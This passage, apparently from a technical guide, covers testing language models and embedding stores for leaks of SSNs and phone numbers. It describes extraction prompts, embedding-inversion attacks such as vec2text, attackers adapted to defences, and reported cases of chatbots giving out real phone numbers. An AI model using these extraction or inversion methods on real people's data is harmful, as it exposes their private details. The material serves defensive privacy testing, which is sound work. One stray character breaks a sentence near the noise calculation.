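Accidental matches are more likely when the model has learned a pattern in the numbers. Suppose all 500 customers have old Oregon numbers, which begin with one of five area numbers, and the model has learned to use only those five. There are 5 × 99 × 9,999 = 4,949,505 such strings, so the expected number of accidental matches is now about 1, and the chance of at least one is 64%. The model has learned something about the customers as a group but hasn't retained anyone's number. The tester would need at least four matches before chance became an unlikely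 explanation.

The cleanest control is a second model trained with the same settings on the same text, except that the tester replaces each real SSN with a random one from the same area and group. The tester runs the same prompts on both models and counts how often each one prints the original 500. Masking the numbers instead would make the baseline too low, because the control wouldn't learn the format or the local area numbers and would print fewer SSNs. Using the original model before fine-tuning as the control has the same weakness, but it's much better than no control.

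If a second training run costs too much, decoys are a reasonable substitute. For each real SSN, the tester makes 100 others with the same area and group numbers and a random serial number, none in the training data. The number of decoys the model prints, divided by 100, is the number of real SSNs it would be expected to print from general patterns alone. Decoys don't show whether the model tends to print one particular string, such as 123-45-6789, so the tester still has to read the matches.

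### Most plausible strings are not in the training data

*On the Privacy of LLMs* measured how many plausible-looking strings pass the second question on the list. The researchers tested seven open models trained on the Pile. In each run, a model continued 5,000 prompts by up to 256 tokens, and the attacker saw only the text. The researchers counted the distinct strings formatted like an email address or phone number, then counted how many of them were in the Enron emails in the training data. They searched only the continuations, so repeating the prompt did not add to a model's count.

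Most of the phone-like and email-like strings that GPT-Neo-1.3B produced were not in the Enron emails. Given prompts such as a request to send an email to an unnamed address, the model produced an average of 939 phone-like strings per run, of which 15 were real Enron numbers, and 1,632 email-like strings, of which 27 were real. Counting every well-formed string as a leak would have overstated the total about sixtyfold. The true number of leaks may be somewhat higher than the matches show, because the researchers could not recognise a genuine number from elsewhere in the Pile.

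GPT-J-6B, the largest of the seven, produced far more real values. These are its averages per run:

| Prompt | Real email addresses | Real phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Blank email header | 374 | 76 |
| Sentence asking for contact details | 114 | 59 |
| First twelve words of a real training email | 413 | 180 |

Giving the attacker real training text instead of a blank header more than doubled the yield of phone numbers but raised the yield of email addresses only slightly. A test that used only blank headers would have understated what a better-informed attacker could extract.

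The study calls all of these values verified, but it had no control model, so some of them may be guesses. Uniform guessing can't explain the GPT-Neo result. Even if every phone number had the same area code, 939 random guesses would match only about three of the 27,262 numbers in the emails. Guessing within a block of numbers that share their first six digits might explain part of it, because a large company often owns thousands of lines in one block. If 3,000 of the 10,000 numbers in a block were in the training data, a model that reproduced the first six digits and picked the last four at random would be right 30% of the time.

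The results on repetition are some help here. This table pools the phone numbers recovered in any of the study's 63 runs:

| Copies in the training data | Numbers in the data | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 564 | 8 | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 8,566 | 135 | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 4,323 | 64 | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 8,238 | 245 | 3.0% |
| 14–45 | 4,146 | 264 | 6.4% |
| 46 or more | 1,425 | 375 | 26.3% |

The climb to 26.3% looks like memorization, since a model that only guessed within blocks would be unlikely to favor the most repeated numbers so heavily. The flat stretch up to five copies is more ambiguous. It is roughly what one would expect if block guessing alone produced a rate of about 1.5% and memorization raised it only at higher copy counts. Testing decoys with the same first six digits would distinguish memorization from block guessing.

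### When the prompt contains most of the answer

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that much of the leakage in earlier studies came from the prompt. They measure how much of the target string $s$ the prompt $p$ already contains:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\nu(s),\nu(p))}{|\nu(s)|}$$

Here $\nu$ removes punctuation and, for phone numbers, everything but the digits. LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters shared by both strings. If the prompt includes the fax number 212-555-0142 and the target is the phone number 212-555-0143, the first nine of the ten digits match, so the overlap is 0.9. A model that copied the fax number and changed the last digit at random would output the target one time in nine.

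They then compute the success rate only for cases with an overlap below a threshold $\tau$:

$$HR(\tau) = \Pr\big[\text{the output contains } s \mid c(s,p) < \tau\big]$$

They call a success that survives a low threshold cue-resistant memorization. Their tests covered 32 languages and three multilingual models, all trained on a public web collection called mC4. In the main test, the model saw the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number and gave its single most likely continuation. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did as follows:

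| | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| Average overlap when recovered | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average overlap when not recovered | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Half of the 118 phone numbers came from French pages, which had many near-duplicate numbers. The researchers read the successful cases and found that the prompt often contained a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed from the correct number by a digit or two.

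They also ran the test on text the models had not trained on, after removing any email address that appeared in the training set. At a given level of overlap, the model succeeded about as often on the unseen text as on its own training data. This is strong evidence that most of those successes did not come from memorization. Prompts that gave only a person's name did worse. The largest model recovered no phone numbers from a name alone, and 12 when the prompt also included the person's email address. In all 12 cases, the email address contained the phone number's digits.

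Luo and colleagues correctly conclude that recovery falls to nearly zero at low overlap for these models, but they go too far in saying that the models recovered phone numbers only at high overlap. Their appendix lists an English number that the largest model recovered with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. The 1.3-billion-parameter model recovered a Lithuanian number with no overlap. These are only a few cases among roughly 50,000 numbers, but a tester should care about them most.

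When they asked the largest model for phone numbers without naming anyone, it produced 2,074 real ones, a rate of 0.28%, which they treat as negligible. This rate should also be compared with chance, because whether it shows any memorization depends on how many numbers were in the training data. If a format allows a billion numbers and 2.8 million of them are in the training set, uniform guessing also gives 0.28%.

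The GPT-J experiment is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that earlier studies mostly measured clues in the prompt. A blank header has no digits that could overlap with a phone number, yet GPT-J produced 76 real ones per run. Some may be guesses within a block, and the model could also have written one number and then varied it. But the most repeated numbers came out far too often for clues in the prompt to fully explain them. The two studies also test different things. Sampling thousands of texts finds whatever the model memorized best, while a prompt for one person's number usually targets something the model has forgotten or never learned.

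Luo and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and their results do not carry over to it. After Wang and Asokan fine-tuned their diffusion models, the same prompts produced complete phone numbers far more often, so clues in the prompts can't explain the increase.

For SSNs, overlap with the prompt is a useful warning sign but a poor reason to exclude a case. If the prompt contains the last four digits, the overlap is 0.44, but a model that correctly supplies the other five has still produced the right combination out of 88,902 possibilities. Scoring the missing digits against their own baseline makes more sense. Overlap also doesn't measure indirect clues, such as a birth date and state that make an older SSN easier to predict. Only a control model or a predictor like Acquisti and Gross's would account for those.

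### Does it matter whether the model remembered or guessed?

A person whose number comes out of a chatbot has the same problem whether the model memorized it or constructed it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* takes this view and counts a real email address as leaked even if the model may have built it from a pattern such as first name, dot, last name. This is the best reply to Luo and colleagues, and it seems correct as a point about harm.

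They would answer that the right fix depends on whether the model memorized the address or inferred it. Some methods edit a model to remove particular details, but if the model inferred the address, such an edit won't stop it from doing so again. Deleting the record and retraining would fail for the same reason.

A tester can report both how many real numbers the system gave out and how many of those it gave out because of training. The two counts may differ widely for email addresses, which a model can often infer from a name. They should be much closer for SSNs, except for the older, partly predictable ones. A number that the user typed in full should count towards neither, since the user already had it.

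### Phone numbers from public chatbots

Nearly all of these checks become difficult outside a laboratory. In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. The story covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026). The story also described a software developer in Israel who got customer service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number.

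Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, describes asking ChatGPT for his own phone number. It gave one he had used for many years before he moved to Australia. The number seemed to come from a PDF of a public records request he had made in 2016, which also contained the old address ChatGPT gave him. This suggests a web lookup, but a public PDF can also end up in training data. Only repeating the test with search switched off could show whether the model could produce the number without it. When Novak asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave one for a different Matt Novak. A tester who checked only that the number was real and the name matched would have counted this as a second leak of his data.

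The case of a Spanish engineer is harder to explain. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre*, reports that Fernando, who withheld his surname, received at least eight calls and messages between August and October from strangers looking for an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop, a clinic, a car wash and a mango delivery. Where he could trace the source, it was usually Gemini Flash, but in one case ChatGPT had given his number as a restaurant's.

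Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) gives competing explanations for why the models produced the number. Fernando, the engineer, has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have been on commercial pages that the models trained on. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, suggests that the models may have made it up and that it keeps recurring because they don't generate digits at random. Google also said it might be a hallucination. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing.

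Something made Fernando's number more likely to appear than others, because it came up repeatedly among about a hundred million possibilities (Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and mostly begin with 6). If the number had once belonged to a business, that would explain one kind of caller better than a mix of calls about pharmacies, bicycles and mangoes, so the variety slightly favors Hernández-Orallo's explanation. However, a second company's chatbot gave the same number, which suggests a shared source such as a web page. Petrini says in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* (Rueda, 2026) that scammers also plant false customer service numbers online and that Google's AI summaries have repeated some of them. A chatbot that gave out a planted number would be looking it up, but nothing suggests that anyone planted Fernando's.

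The empty web search rules out very little, because the page may have disappeared after a model trained on it. Asking the same chatbot for the numbers of invented businesses, with search switched off, would be more informative. If it still gave Fernando's number, that would show the model can produce the number without linking it to a real business. The number could still be one that the model memorized and reuses, or just a sequence of digits that it tends to produce. Only the developer could tell which, by searching the training data.

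## Protecting embeddings and training data, and testing again

The most reliable fix for both routes is for the company to replace the SSN before the text reaches the embedding model or the training set. If Dale Pruitt's message reads "social is [SSN]" by then, no attack can recover his digits from the vector or the trained model. The other defences matter mainly for SSNs that this step misses.

### Finding the numbers to replace

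Most detectors start with a pattern. This one, in a notation that many programming languages share, finds SSNs written with hyphens:

```
\b(?!000|666|9\d\d)\d{3}-(?!00)\d{2}-(?!0000)\d{4}\b
```

`\d` matches any digit, the brackets that begin with `?!` exclude impossible area, group and serial numbers, and `\b` stops the pattern from matching part of a longer run of digits. The pattern misses Pruitt's number because of its 666, and would miss any other number that breaks the format rules. A team that tests its detector on such invented SSNs has to switch those exclusions off first, or it will measure a miss rate of 100%.

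Even without the exclusions, a lot depends on how the customer types:

| What the customer writes | Hyphens required | Hyphens or spaces optional |
|---|---|---|
| 666-48-1357 | found | found |
| 666 48 1357 | missed | found |
| 666481357 | missed | found |
| 666-48-13 57 | missed | missed |
| 666-48-135 (last digit dropped) | missed | missed |
| six six six, four eight, one three five seven | missed | missed |
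| the last four are 1357 | missed | missed |

The looser pattern also flags every nine-digit order number. The format rules exclude few of these, because 89% of random nine-digit strings pass them. Requiring a word such as "social" or "SSN" nearby removes most of the false alarms, but it also misses numbers in messages that say only "here's my number". In training data, a team can usually use the looser pattern, because masking an order number by mistake does very little harm to a support model. In a search database, a wrongly masked order number may matter more.

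Measured accuracy depends on the detector and the data, as the tobacco documents and the web text showed. Even at a rate like Presidio's 97% on the tobacco pages, a detector that misses 3% of the 2,000 SSNs in a training set leaves 60 behind. Lukas and colleagues likewise concluded that masking personal details in general reduces leakage but does not prevent it.

A company that already holds its customers' SSNs can improve on pattern matching by searching each message for those numbers, after stripping separators and converting spelled-out digits to numerals. This produces few false alarms and catches SSNs with odd spacing, but it misses mistyped SSNs and those of people who aren't customers.

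### What to put in the gap

A fixed marker such as [SSN] contains no information about the digits. Staff can no longer find a message by searching for the number, but embeddings are bad at that anyway, and an ordinary access-controlled database does it better.

Some teams prefer to replace each SSN with a code that stays the same for each customer, so they can still link messages. A plain hash, which scrambles the number by a public formula, is unsafe because there are only 889 million valid SSNs. One graphics processor can try a billion a second, so an attacker could hash them all in under a second and look up the match. The code has to be random or depend on a secret key. Keeping the last four digits is also a poor compromise, since banks ask for those digits.

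Realistic fake numbers make it hard to pick out a real SSN that the detector missed. But a random valid number may well belong to a stranger, and a number from a range never used for SSNs is easy to recognize as fake.

Any replacement has to cover the agent's reply as well as the customer's message, because in the OpenAI experiments, models memorized numbers most strongly when they appeared in the answer but not in the input. The company also has to re-embed its old messages and delete the old vectors, including those in backups.

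Replacing personal details is less secure in prose than in fixed-format data such as social security numbers. *Reconstruction of Differentially Private* (2024) examines how language models can restore details from text that a privacy method has altered. A model may well have learned a famous person's employer in training, or be able to infer it, but it has no basis for inferring nine random digits.

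### Four ways to blur a vector

Pan and colleagues proposed four defences for embeddings and made a preliminary comparison of privacy and usefulness. They did not test any of them on the citizen ID, so their comparison can't show how well a defence hides a birth date, let alone an SSN.

Rounding keeps only a few decimal places of each number in the vector. In a vector of 768 numbers with a length of 1, a typical entry is about 0.036, so rounding to two decimals keeps much of the detail. Rounding to one decimal turns roughly five entries in six into zero, which would make searches much less accurate.

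Laplace noise changes each entry of an embedding by a random amount drawn from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. More noise gives more privacy but worse search results, and the team can choose how much to add.

An adversarially trained mapping is a small network $D$ that rewrites the vector while a simulated attacker $A$ tries to read the secret $s$ from the result. In outline, training solves

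$$\min_{D}\max_{A}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_A(s\mid D(z))\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|D(z)-z\|^2$$

The first term rewards hiding $s$ from the best attacker found so far, and the second penalizes changes to the vector. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the vector more useful but less private. The defense may fail against a real attacker who uses a better network than the simulated one.

Subspace projection finds the directions in which the vector varies with the secret and removes them:

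$$z' = (I - VV^{\top})\,z$$

where the columns of $V$ are those directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1. If the digits occupy only a few directions, the search loses little. But projection removes only what a linear formula can find, and, as the arithmetic experiments showed, classifiers of other types can read digits that linear ones miss.

### Noise and quantization against vec2text

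The later tests give figures for noise and for a form of rounding. Seputis and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, to GTR-base vectors and found the best balance at a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry. They also tried 8-bit quantization, which stores each entry as one of about 256 levels. Search quality here is nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 for how near the top the relevant results appear:

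| Dataset | Search quality before | After | BLEU of reconstructions before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| SciFact (science) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| Quora (short questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |

Quantization barely reduced search quality, but it helped least on Quora, whose questions average about 16 tokens and are probably the closest of the five datasets to support messages.

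Both results come from the released attack models, which were trained on unprotected vectors. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker could train on quantized vectors instead. That seems likely to work, because the rounding errors are tiny. If the largest entry in a vector is 0.15, each level is about 0.0012 wide and no entry moves by more than 0.0006. Quantization is also repeatable, so an attacker who knows the rest of a message can embed it with each candidate number, quantize the vectors in the same way, and find the one that matches exactly.

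Zhang and colleagues showed how much the choice of attack matters. With noise of 0.01, their ZSinvert attack scored a token F1 of 53.8 on GTR-base vectors, compared with 54.4 without noise. Noise of 0.1 cut the score to 32.2 but made the vectors useless for search. The researchers concluded that embeddings need the same protection as the documents they were made from.

The loss of accuracy from adding noise also depends on the task. *ALGEN* reports that, on GTR-base vectors of film reviews, noise of 0.05 reduced the overlap between the reconstructed and original text from 18.1 to 9.9, compared with 6.6 for random text. A classifier that sorted the reviews into positive and negative lost little accuracy, falling from 85.5% to 83.5%. A company that uses its vectors only to sort messages can therefore add more noise than one that searches them.

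### How much noise hides a digit?

None of these scores measures digits, but a short calculation gives an idea of the noise required. Suppose two versions of a message differ in one digit, and their vectors, each of length 1, have a cosine similarity of $c$. The distance between them is $d=\sqrt{2-2c}$. An attacker who knows both versions picks the one closer to the noisy vector. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry, the attacker picks the wrong one with probability

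$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. An attacker who learned nothing would be wrong half the time.

| Similarity of the two versions | Wrong choices, noise 0.01 | Wrong choices, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 1 in a trillion | 24% |
| 0.999 | 1.3% | 41% |
| 0.9999 | 24% | 47% |

At a noise level of 0.01, the noise in a 768-number vector has a length of about 0.28, twice the distance between the embeddings of two versions of a message with a similarity of 0.99. This noise hardly hinders the attacker because it is spread over 768 directions, and only the part along the line between the two embeddings can mislead the attacker. The same noise gives real protection when the similarity is 0.9999. A tester can谈 determine within minutes which case applies by embedding a few hundred messages before and after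 changing one digit and measuring the similarity of each pair.

The company should also add noise to each text only once. If it draws new noise every time it rebuilds its index, someone with 25 old backups can average them and cut the noise to a fifth.

### Defences aimed at particular information

Tsai and colleagues designed SPARSE to put most of the noise where the sensitive information is. It trains on pairs of sentences, one with the sensitive words and one without, and learns which entries of the vector distinguish them. Those entries then get more noise than the rest. The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, sets the overall amount, and a smaller value means more noise. These are the results against vec2text on a set of financial questions:

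| $\varepsilon$ | Sensitive tokens recovered, Laplace | SPARSE | Search quality (of 100), Laplace | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.6% | 8.5% | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 35.2% | 31.6% | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 55.7% | 53.4% | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| 40 | 68.9% | 68.1% | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| No noise | 77.4% | 77.4% | 33.6 | 33.6 |

SPARSE beats Laplace noise in every row, but at the setting that keeps 97% of the search quality, the attack still recovers more than half of the sensitive tokens. Reducing that to a third lowers search quality by 30%. On clinical notes, with $\varepsilon$ at 10, recovery of patients' ages fell from 58% to 29% with SPARSE and to 32% with Laplace noise.

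A team can't copy these values of $\varepsilon$ and expect the same results. By the paper's definition, Laplace noise on a 768-number vector has an average length of $768/\varepsilon$, or about 77 when $\varepsilon$ is 10. GTR-base vectors normally have a length of 1, and noise that large would ruin any search, so the experiments presumably scaled the vectors or the noise. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Laplace noise protects against reconstruction better than Gaussian noise at every $\varepsilon$ tested, but that comparison is hard to use unless both kinds of noise leave the vectors equally useful.

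SPARSE might work poorly for SSNs as designed. Comparing sentences with and without an SSN shows which embedding entries signal that a number is present, but the digits themselves may affect other entries. An entry that SPARSE scores as harmless can get as little as a thousandth of the noise added to a fully sensitive one. Training SPARSE on pairs of messages with different SSNs would be a better start, though nobody seems to have tried this.

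Testing with vec2text alone can also understate how much a protected embedding leaks. When no noise was added, vec2text did better than a simple word classifier on general sentences. But with SPARSE at an $\varepsilon$ of 5, vec2text recovered 4% of the sensitive tokens and the classifier recovered 18%. A segment attack also uses simple classifiers, so it may still work against noise that stops an inversion attack.

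Another approach stores the vectors of search queries instead of the message's own vector. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, had a language model write queries that each document might answer, and stored the vectors of ten such queries. Search quality stayed close to that of the original vectors on most of ten datasets. The largest loss was on ArguAna, where the score fell from 0.41 to 0.34. The text that vec2text recovered from a stored vector shared about 27% of its words with the document on average, or 34% when the attacker knew about the defence and tried to piece the document together from several queries.

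The risk to SSNs depends on whether the generated queries contain them. The published example copies technical names such as TSPAN7 from the document, so a model could easily write "refund for Dale Pruitt, 666-48-1357". The digits would make up a larger share of that short query's vector than of the original message's. The company should run its detector on the queries as well as the messages.

### Retesting with an attacker who knows the defence

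An attack trained on clean vectors may score low only because the vectors have changed. For example, multiplying every vector by a secret number would confuse some attacks, but Feng and colleagues point out that rescaling the vectors to length 1 undoes the multiplication.

In a fair retest, the tester also applies the defence to the attacker's training vectors. This is easy for a segment attack, where the tester embeds the invented messages, passes the vectors through the defence and retrains the classifiers. If the defence adds random noise, the training data should include each message several times with different noise, so that the classifiers learn to ignore the noise. The tester should assume that the attacker knows the method and its settings, but not any secret key or the particular noise added to the stolen vector.

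Adapting vec2text takes more work. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a pipeline that first learns to remove noise from vectors, then trains a text generator on the cleaned vectors, and finally adjusts both parts together on noisy vectors. The corrector also trains on cleaned vectors, including the cleaned vectors of its own guesses. Training uses up to 7 million text examples. A team without the computing power for this can still retrain its classifiers and repeat the exhaustive search on messages with known wording.

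### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates is the simplest way to protect SSNs that the detector missed in training data. GPT-style models reproduced phone numbers that appeared 46 or more times in the Pile far more often than those that appeared once. Email threads can create duplicates because each reply may quote Pruitt's message again.

Standard deduplication software looks for identical or nearly identical text, so it would keep all four messages that Pruitt worded differently. This gap is serious because the Hubble experiments found that varied wording can make a detail easier to extract using only a person's name. The team can also group messages by customer and limit how many it uses from each. Neither step protects a number that the model memorizes from a single copy.

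### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. If two training sets $X$ and $X'$ differ in one record, a private training method $M$ satisfies

$$\Pr[M(X)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(X')\in O]+\delta$$

for every set of possible results $O$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual method changes each training update in two ways. It first computes the gradient $g_i$ for each example, which is the change to the parameters that the example calls for, and shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$. It then adds random noise to the sum:

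$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $B$ for the batch size.

Carlini and colleagues tested this with planted numbers on a small network. Without private training, the planted number's exposure was 31.0 and the test loss, a measure of error on new text, was 1.17. With private training and the same optimizer, RMSProp, exposure fell to between 1.1 and 3.2, but test loss rose to at least 1.26. An unplanted number would reach an exposure of 3.2 about one time in nine, so these values indicate almost no memorization. Dropout and early stopping, two common ways to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, did not prevent memorization.

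The protection held even in runs where $\varepsilon$ was about a billion, which is far too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The guarantee covers the worst possible record and an attacker who observes every update, while a real canary is much easier to protect. A random SSN tends to produce a large gradient that no other example shares. Clipping that gradient limits its effect on the model, and the noise can hide what remains. The model still learns grammar and common phrases because thousands of examples push its weights in the same direction.

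Google has since used the method for the whole pretraining run of VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters. The guarantee is $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google prompted the model with 50 tokens of training text and detected no memorization. At this scale, the method reduced performance considerably, to about the level of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

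Under that guarantee, if an SSN appears in one sequence, an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try rises from 1 in 889 million to at most about 1 in 119 million. If it appears in four sequences, that limit rises to about 1 in 280,000. Lukas and colleagues also found that privacy at the level of single sentences still left about 3% of personal details exposed. A company should therefore treat all of one customer's messages as a single record when it sets up private training. Starting from a private model such as VaultGemma doesn't protect support messages if the company then fine-tunes the model on them without private training.

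### Filters, unlearning and editing

An output filter checks each reply and blocks anything shaped like an SSN. It is quick to install and worth having, but the number is still in the model, and the filter misses the same kinds of strings as the detector for incoming text. It also offers no protection against someone who obtains the model's parameters. The filter should block every SSN-shaped string, because one that blocked only real customers' numbers would confirm which numbers are real.

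Unlearning trains the model further to make a chosen string less likely, while editing changes selected parameters directly. Either may stop the model from printing Pruitt's number but leave it near the top of the ranking. The tester should measure exposure before and after, each time with several different wordings around the number.

The result can also be too low. If unlearning pushes Pruitt's number to the bottom of the list, an attacker can find it by searching from the bottom up. An unlearned number should be no easier to find than one that was never in the training data, so a group of unlearned canaries should be spread through the ranking as the held-out controls are.

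Further training may make a removed number extractable again. Borkar and colleagues found that some email addresses became extractable only after the model had trained on other people's addresses. A team that relies on unlearning or editing therefore has to repeat the exposure test after every later round of training.

For a small fine-tuned model, it is usually simpler to delete the number from the training data and retrain from the original model. This certainly removes what the model learned from that record, but it can expose someone else's information, as happened with the email addresses, so the new test has to cover everyone in the data.

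### When to test again and what should block a release

The company should repeat the embedding tests whenever it changes the embedding model, the vector length, the noise or the way it splits messages. It should run the memorization tests after every training run, on the exact version of the model that customers will use. If it changes the detector, it should repeat both sets of tests, because the detector affects both the embeddings and the training data.

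Each retest should keep the old settings so the scores can be compared, and add an attacker adapted to the new defence. It should also use newly drawn numbers, since a team that tunes a defence on one set may protect only that set. The canaries should be added to the training data without passing through the detector, because they represent the numbers it misses. If 60 SSNs remain in the training data and up to 3% of canaries that appear only once can be extracted, the company should plan for up to two leaks.

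The team should set its limits before it sees any results. These are reasonable ones for the tests described earlier:

| Test | Block the release if | Chance of this with no leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 SSNs printed by the model, 500 real ones in the training data | one is a verified leak | about 1 in 178, if the model picks digits uniformly |
| 100 canaries from the 666 batch, each planted once | any has an exposure of 14 bits or more | about 1 in 160 |
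| Last four digits from 10,000 vectors, five guesses each | 13 or more are right | about 1 in 500 |

It is a good sign if an exhaustive search fails on messages whose wording is known. If the search succeeds, the company can still use the vectors internally, but it should store and share them under the same rules as the messages. The company should stop the release if it verifies that a real SSN has leaked, even if every average has improved since the last test.
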